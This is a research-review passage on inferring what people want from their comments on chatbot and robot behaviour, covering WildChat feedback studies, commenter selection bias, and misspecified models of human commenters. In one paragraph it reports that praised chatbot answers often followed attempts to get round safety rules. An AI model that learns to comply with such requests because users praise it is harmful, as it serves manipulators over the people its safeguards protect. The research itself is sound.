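In practice, the method relies on the language model's ability to follow instructions and doesn't need to explain why the user raised one point and left out another. It treats the absence of a comment as close to no evidence. In the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, replies that changed the subject gave scores near zero, with a few slightly positive ones.

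Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback improved Qwen3-8B on all five tests of instruction-following, reasoning and writing, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, it gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, but its other scores changed by no more than 0.6, and two of them fell slightly. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on hard technical questions. Training it to imitate the answers in the conversations cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. This rules out the old answers as the source of the gains, but it is an easy baseline to beat, because many of those answers came from weaker models and had drawn complaints.

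The method could also adapt a model to one person. After 50 replies from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers over 85% of the time. However, the researchers had told the simulated users to comment only on the preferences in their profile. Real users also mention other things and leave out some of their preferences.

### Improvements that judges miss

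Other researchers have had less success with users' replies. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once from scratch. A reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time when it was not given the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Training on the improved answers helped on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

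Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that automatic judges are partly to blame. They had a language model introduce errors into good answers, for example by deleting an essential step, so that they knew what needed fixing. Without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors and the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43%. With feedback, these figures rose to 96% and 78%. In cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the error, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that version 81% of the time for Qwen but only 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash. Errors that a strong model can't find without help also seem to be hard for an automatic judge to notice.

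With real user complaints, the judge chose the version that had dealt with the complaint in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. These figures are less certain because Gemini 3.1 Pro also decided whether each revision dealt with the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check. Agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 in the experiment with deliberate errors.

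This is a problem for any method that filters users' comments with a reward model. The filter was essential in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but if their reward model had the same weakness as these judges, it would have discarded some of the most informative comments.

### Who comments at all

Unlike annotators, who have to comment on every answer they are given, users can choose not to comment. In the multi-turn WildChat conversations that Jin and colleagues analysed, 26.5% of user messages asked again with feedback, 4.8% asked again without any, and 1.25% expressed praise. The rest were opening or new requests. Excluding opening requests, about 36% of messages asked again with feedback, 21 times as many as expressed praise. Jin and colleagues suggest that praise is rare because satisfied users often leave.

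The rate depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification, whereas Jin and colleagues treated a substantially reworded request as a new one. Both figures also leave out conversations that ended after one answer, which made up about 6,000 of the 20,000 in the selected collection that Kleine Buening and colleagues started from. Some of those users had what they needed and others had probably given up, but the two cases look the same in the logs.

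A developer who ignores users who don't comment can make a chatbot worse for most people. Suppose a chatbot gives long answers to 200 users, of whom 140 like them and 60 want short ones. If 20% of the dissatisfied users complain, the developer receives 12 requests for shorter answers. The developer shortens the answers, which leaves the other 140 users dissatisfied. If only 5% of them complain, the developer receives 7 complaints, fewer than before, even though more than twice as many users are dissatisfied.

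Praise can also mislead. In both collections that Liu and colleagues studied, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise a model for answering an inappropriate request that it could have refused. In the LMSYS collection, where people came mainly to test and compare chatbots, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Training a model to repeat praised answers would reward it for complying with such requests. Refusals explained little of the criticism, since they made up less than 3% of answers in every group.

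Researchers also select which users to learn from. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. Jin and colleagues kept only English-speaking users with between 3 and 100 conversations, then used a language model to select those who gave meaningful feedback. The 100 users in their own test had also given substantial feedback. Their results therefore show that learning from people who comment helps such users, but the effect on quieter users could be different. The mix of users also matters, because training on conversations with 1,268 users produced a better model than training on a similar amount of data from 10.

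These habits may change. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from chats and found that newer conversations tended to contain more. Jin and colleagues expect people to comment more once they know that a model learns from what they write. That knowledge would also give some people a reason to manipulate the model, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell a hostile reply from an honest one.

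Developers could measure part of the bias by asking a random sample of users for a comment, including people who would otherwise have left without commenting. If one group commented four times as often as another, each comment from the quieter group could count four times as much. This wouldn't help with people who also ignore the request.

Users' comments do have an advantage over annotators' critiques, because they express the users' own preferences. The annotators described earlier followed guidelines about what makes a good answer, and participants in many of the robot and game studies worked from preferences that researchers had given them. A WildChat user who asks for a longer essay presumably wants one. But a genuine preference may belong to only one person. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify real complaints, it labelled only 47.9% as ones that should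 apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, that is good evidence about their own diet but very little evidence about what other people eat.

Users' comments are therefore better evidence for adapting a chatbot to the person who wrote them than for changing it for everyone. When a chatbot learns separately for each user, differences in how often people comment matter only because it will learn little about those who rarely comment. It still has to allow for what each person leaves out of their comments.

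## Testing the model of the commenter

A learner that accounts for what people leave out has to assume some rule for how they comment. If people don't follow that rule, the comment model is misspecified, and the learner can become confident about the wrong reward. Most research on this problem is about people who demonstrate a task instead of commenting on it, but the inference is similar because the learner still infers what a person wants from what she did.

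A wrong model of a person can harm reward inference more than the faults it overlooks. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various systematic faults, such as looking only a few steps ahead. When the learner knew about these faults, they sometimes made the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. Assuming that everyone was rational apart from random slips hurt inference far more than the differences between the faults did.

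### Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot should assume that people are trying to teach it. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who just wants to get somewhere takes each route half the time, while someone who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees a person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is just walking, should be 67% sure that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, will be certain. The pragmatic robot draws a strong conclusion from something she didn't do, as a coffee robot might when its owner doesn't mention speed.

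Milli and Dragan proved that the results of the four pairings always have the same order, from best to worst:

1. Pragmatic robot with a teacher
2. Literal robot with a teacher
3. Literal robot with an ordinary person
4. Pragmatic robot with an ordinary person

The proof ranks the four pairings of robot and person in three steps, and neighbouring pairings can tie. First, the pragmatic robot responds to a teacher in the best possible way, so it does at least as well with a teacher as the literal robot does. Second, if teaching helps the literal robot, as assumed, that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person. Third, the literal robot responds to an ordinary person in the best possible way, so it does at least as well with that person as the pragmatic robot does.

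The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but it may not do better on average. For example, scores of 10, 5, 4.9 and 4.8 points for the four pairings would fit the theorem, yet a designer who expects even a few teachers should choose the pragmatic robot.

The experimental results favoured the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used routes that 60 people had taken through a grid for an earlier study. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step, so there were eight possible rewards. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group knew that somebody would learn from their route and also received the learner's points as a bonus. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

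The robots had to work out which of the eight rewards each person had. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with ordinary people than the literal robot did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with teachers, but the difference was not significant.

One reason is that many of the people who were supposed to teach didn't behave like the teacher in the model. The literal model better described 89.7% of the ordinary group, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 30% of the teachers behaved like ordinary people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead in that simulation, so real people must also have departed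 from the model in other ways.

Milli and Dragan suggest that robots should interpret people literally and be made easier to teach. This advice may apply less to comments, because people usually comment to tell somebody something, whereas they walk across a grid to reach the goal whether or not anyone is learning from them. Pragmatic learners beat literal ones in the games with coloured shapes and mushrooms, except on the mushroom guides' descriptions.

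### How far a small error can spread

No comment model will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward is very far from the one the learner infers. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

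The encouraging result is that, under an extra condition,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / k) × average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities differ from the true ones. Halving it halves the limit on the error. The condition is roughly that as a weight increases, an action that has become less likely can't become more likely again, and k is a positive number that measures how strongly this condition holds.

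Comments may break this condition. An owner who doesn't mind spills won't mention them, and one who minds them a little may. But an owner who minds them a lot may say nothing, assuming that the robot's makers have already dealt with the problem. In that case, as the weight on spills grows, silence becomes less likely at first and then more likely.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like the real players, the error in the inferred reward shrank, with no sudden failures. However, the only unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad. A reward with many features leaves more room for mistaking one feature for another.

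Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of weights. Doubling every weight changes no decision but can produce a large distance, while a set of tiny weights is close to its exact opposite. They instead compare how two rewards rank the available policies. By this measure, none of the usual models of behaviour can guarantee a small error in the reward, even when the person departs only very slightly from the model. A slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount future rewards can also lead to a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

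These are worst cases across a very wide range of rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that a narrower range might avoid some of them. A comment on one finished motion may not involve discounting. Their measure also doesn't account for how strongly a person feels, so confusing a very slight liking for speed with a very slight dislike counts as a large error, although the owner would lose little.

Misjudging only how reliably people pick the better option can be harmless, because the learner infers weights that are too large or too small but in the right proportions. Skalse and Abate report this for two common models, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same. It also holds for the softmax for mentions if importance is the only influence on what people mention. But if an owner is watching her laptop, her attention favours one feature,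 which changes the proportions. Misjudging reliability also matters when the robot combines comments with comparisons, because the robot will give one of them too much influence.

### How much to assume

A designer can ignore how people choose which feature to mention, assume one rule for that choice, or let the learner consider several rules. Ignoring the choice is sensible when the designer has no data on what people mention, when a question determined the topic, or when comparisons can easily supply the missing information. But ignoring it loses information, and with many owners it can also bias the estimate of their average preference, as the example with 100 owners showed.

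Assuming a single rule for how people choose what to comment on makes sense if that rule has predicted what similar people mentioned when asked the same question about similar behaviour. The assumption is also easier to justify when mistakes do little harm and the owner can correct them. If a robot slows down unnecessarily, its owner will probably complain, but if it stops keeping the cup upright, it may scald somebody before the owner can correct it.

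To consider several rules, the learner averages their predictions:

P(f | w, ξ) = Σ P(m) × P(f | w, ξ, m)

Here m is a rule and P(m) is the learner's belief in it. Suppose the three candidates mind closeness and speed with strengths of 3 and 0, 3 and 2, and 1 and 2, and the robot gives equal probability to the softmax rule and to a rule that people name one of the two features at random. After one mention of closeness, its beliefs in the candidates are 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22. These are more cautious than the 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14 it would reach using the softmax rule alone.

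Comments alone may never be enough to tell which rule is right. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and the model of her behaviour from her behaviour alone, so a learner must assume the model or learn it from other data. Comparisons can provide such data. Suppose they have already shown that an owner minds speed more than closeness, with strengths of 2 and 1, but she names closeness after each of three different motions. Each mention has a probability of 27% under the softmax rule and 50% under the random rule. If the three choices are independent, the probability the robot assigns to the softmax rule falls from 50% to 13%.

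People make similar adjustments. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments in which listeners usually drew conclusions from a speaker's choice of words. The effect disappeared when the speaker kept naming objects wrongly and giving too much or too little detail. Language models seem less able to act on such evidence. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), two of three models became less confident when a speaker was unreliable, but this didn't consistently lead them to ask useful questions. Some guessed anyway, and others wasted questions on the reliable speaker.

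Considering several rules helps only if one of them is roughly right. In the mushroom study, the learner that inferred the speaker's horizon did well partly because the horizon was one of the main things that varied. Merker and colleagues describe robots that check whether any of their candidate explanations fits what a person did and flag the input if none does. A robot could check a surprising comment the same way and, if no explanation fits, ask a question before changing its reward.

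### A test on new people

Tests so far have mostly measured whether a learner's reward predicted the right option. A comment model should also predict which features people mention. To test those predictions, a researcher needs comments and comparisons from the same people, and should estimate each person's weights from the comparisons alone. Otherwise the comment model would help produce the weights used to test it.

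The model should be tested on different people from those used to fit it. When Sumers and colleagues trained their neural network on the game with coloured shapes, they held out both teachers and reward functions, so the test used unfamiliar preferences expressed by people whose way of speaking the network had not learned.

The following data are invented. Twenty new people watch the coffee robot make the same fast, close motion, and each names one feature.

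| Minds closeness, minds speed | People | Named closeness | Named speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The researcher compares the softmax with two other rules. The base rate gives everybody a 70% chance of naming closeness, because 70% of an earlier group named it. The strict rule gives the more important feature a 99% chance of being named.

The researcher then tests the rewards on an unseen choice between a fast, distant motion and a slow, close one. People with strengths of 1 and 2 pick the slow, close motion, and everyone else picks the fast, distant one. For each rule, the learner starts with the earlier group's proportions (40%, 30% and 30%), updates them on the person's one mention, and predicts her choice. The loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the learner gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better.

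| Rule | Mentions predicted | Loss on mentions | Choices predicted | Loss on choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 14 of 20 | 0.61 | 14 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Softmax | 16 of 20 | 0.41 | 16 of 20 | 0.48 |
| Strict | 16 of 20 | 0.93 | 16 of 20 | 0.93 |

The softmax predicts mentions well, and using it also improves the predicted choices. The strict rule gets just as many right, but it assigns so much probability to the wrong answer in the other four cases that its loss is higher than the base rate's. Accuracy alone would therefore not distinguish the two rules, but judged by loss, ignoring the choice of feature would be better than using the strict rule.

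Next, the researcher shuffles the mentions among the 20 people. If the feature a person mentions carries information about that person's weights, the softmax should now do worse. Its average loss rises from 0.41 to 0.87 on mentions and from 0.48 to 0.79 on choices. Of the 38,760 ways to assign the six mentions of speed, only 310 (0.8%) would give a loss on mentions as low as the original, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

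With real comments, the researcher should shuffle mentions only among people who saw the same motion. The learner should still use each person's real comment when updating on its content, and use the shuffled mention only when updating on the choice of feature. Shuffling whole comments would also give the learner the wrong content for each person, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't show that the choice of feature had mattered.

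Both scores are necessary because a model that predicts behaviour better doesn't always estimate the reward better. When Milli and Dragan gave their robot a mixture of the literal and teaching models, the mixture described people's routes much better, but the robot inferred the reward no more accurately. They also constructed an example with nine observations of two types of person. One model gave the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other did, but gave the correct types a lower probability overall (0.125 against 0.148, after correcting an error in the published sum).

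In that example, the better predictor lost only because the learner's prior gave both types equal probability, when one was twice as common as the other. With the correct prior, it wins by 0.148 to 0.128. A researcher who finds that better predictions of mentions lead to worse rewards should check the learner's prior before rejecting the comment model.

### Recorded comments, live comments and questions afterwards

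Recorded comments let a researcher test many learners on identical data, but they describe another learner's mistakes. In the game with coloured shapes, the literal learner scored higher than the neural network on recorded messages but not with live teachers. A final comparison should therefore use live feedback, with people assigned to learners at random.

Live tests can also show whether people change what they say once they know how the learner interprets it. Earlier studies reviewed by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that annotators often adjust their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. If an owner discovers that the robot treats silence as indifference, she may start listing everything she cares about, and a mention model fitted to her earlier comments would then be wrong.

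After people have written their last comment, the researcher can ask why they left out each feature, offering the five reasons for silence listed earlier as possible answers. Asking earlier would draw their attention to those features and change their later comments.

The answers will be imperfect, because people can explain choices they never made. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot responses and then justified their choices. On 200 occasions, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

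Some explanations still matched the original choice, so not all of them were invented. But researchers shouldn't rely on explanations alone. They can check them against comparisons between options that differ in a single feature.

### When participants know their weights

In many of the experiments that tested comment models, including the games with coloured shapes and flights, researchers told people what to want. Milli and Dragan's participants also knew which colours were dangerous. This lets researchers compare the learned reward with the true one, but it also removes much of the uncertainty people have about their own preferences.

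In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed participants quantities calculated from the true reward while they chose. The participants' choices then closely followed the rule that the learner assumed. The researchers call this a proof of concept, because outside a laboratory nobody knows the reward in advance.

People can know their own weights fairly well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers compared each person's reports with weights estimated from that person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The film task, which had the lowest correlation, was also the most realistic, because people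 had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, whereas the homes were imaginary.

The participants had just made 100 choices and were working from a list of attributes, but someone commenting on a robot has neither advantage. Only 40% of participants seemed to combine all the attributes in a weighted sum, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute. So a linear reward may describe many people poorly, even if they can accurately report what they paid attention to.

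Other decisions are harder to report on. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, compared the weights parents reported with the weights estimated from their decisions. The two sets of weights would have led to different choices in 16% of 2,828 cases. If such a parent explains a choice honestly, even a perfect comment model would recover what she believes about her preferences, which may differ from what drives her choices.

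Some people may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often form an opinion only when someone asks for it, especially about unfamiliar or moral questions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The result therefore depends heavily on whose answers count, though this doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right.

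Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions at a later date, in different words and in a different order. The same checks would help in a test of comments. A researcher could first fit a mention model to people with assigned weights, then test it on people judging a robot in their own kitchen. If the model's loss rises, it may not describe how people talk about their own preferences, or the estimates of people's weights may be less accurate. Repeating some of the comparisons a week later would help tell these explanations apart, because it would show how much the estimated weights change while the robot stays the same.
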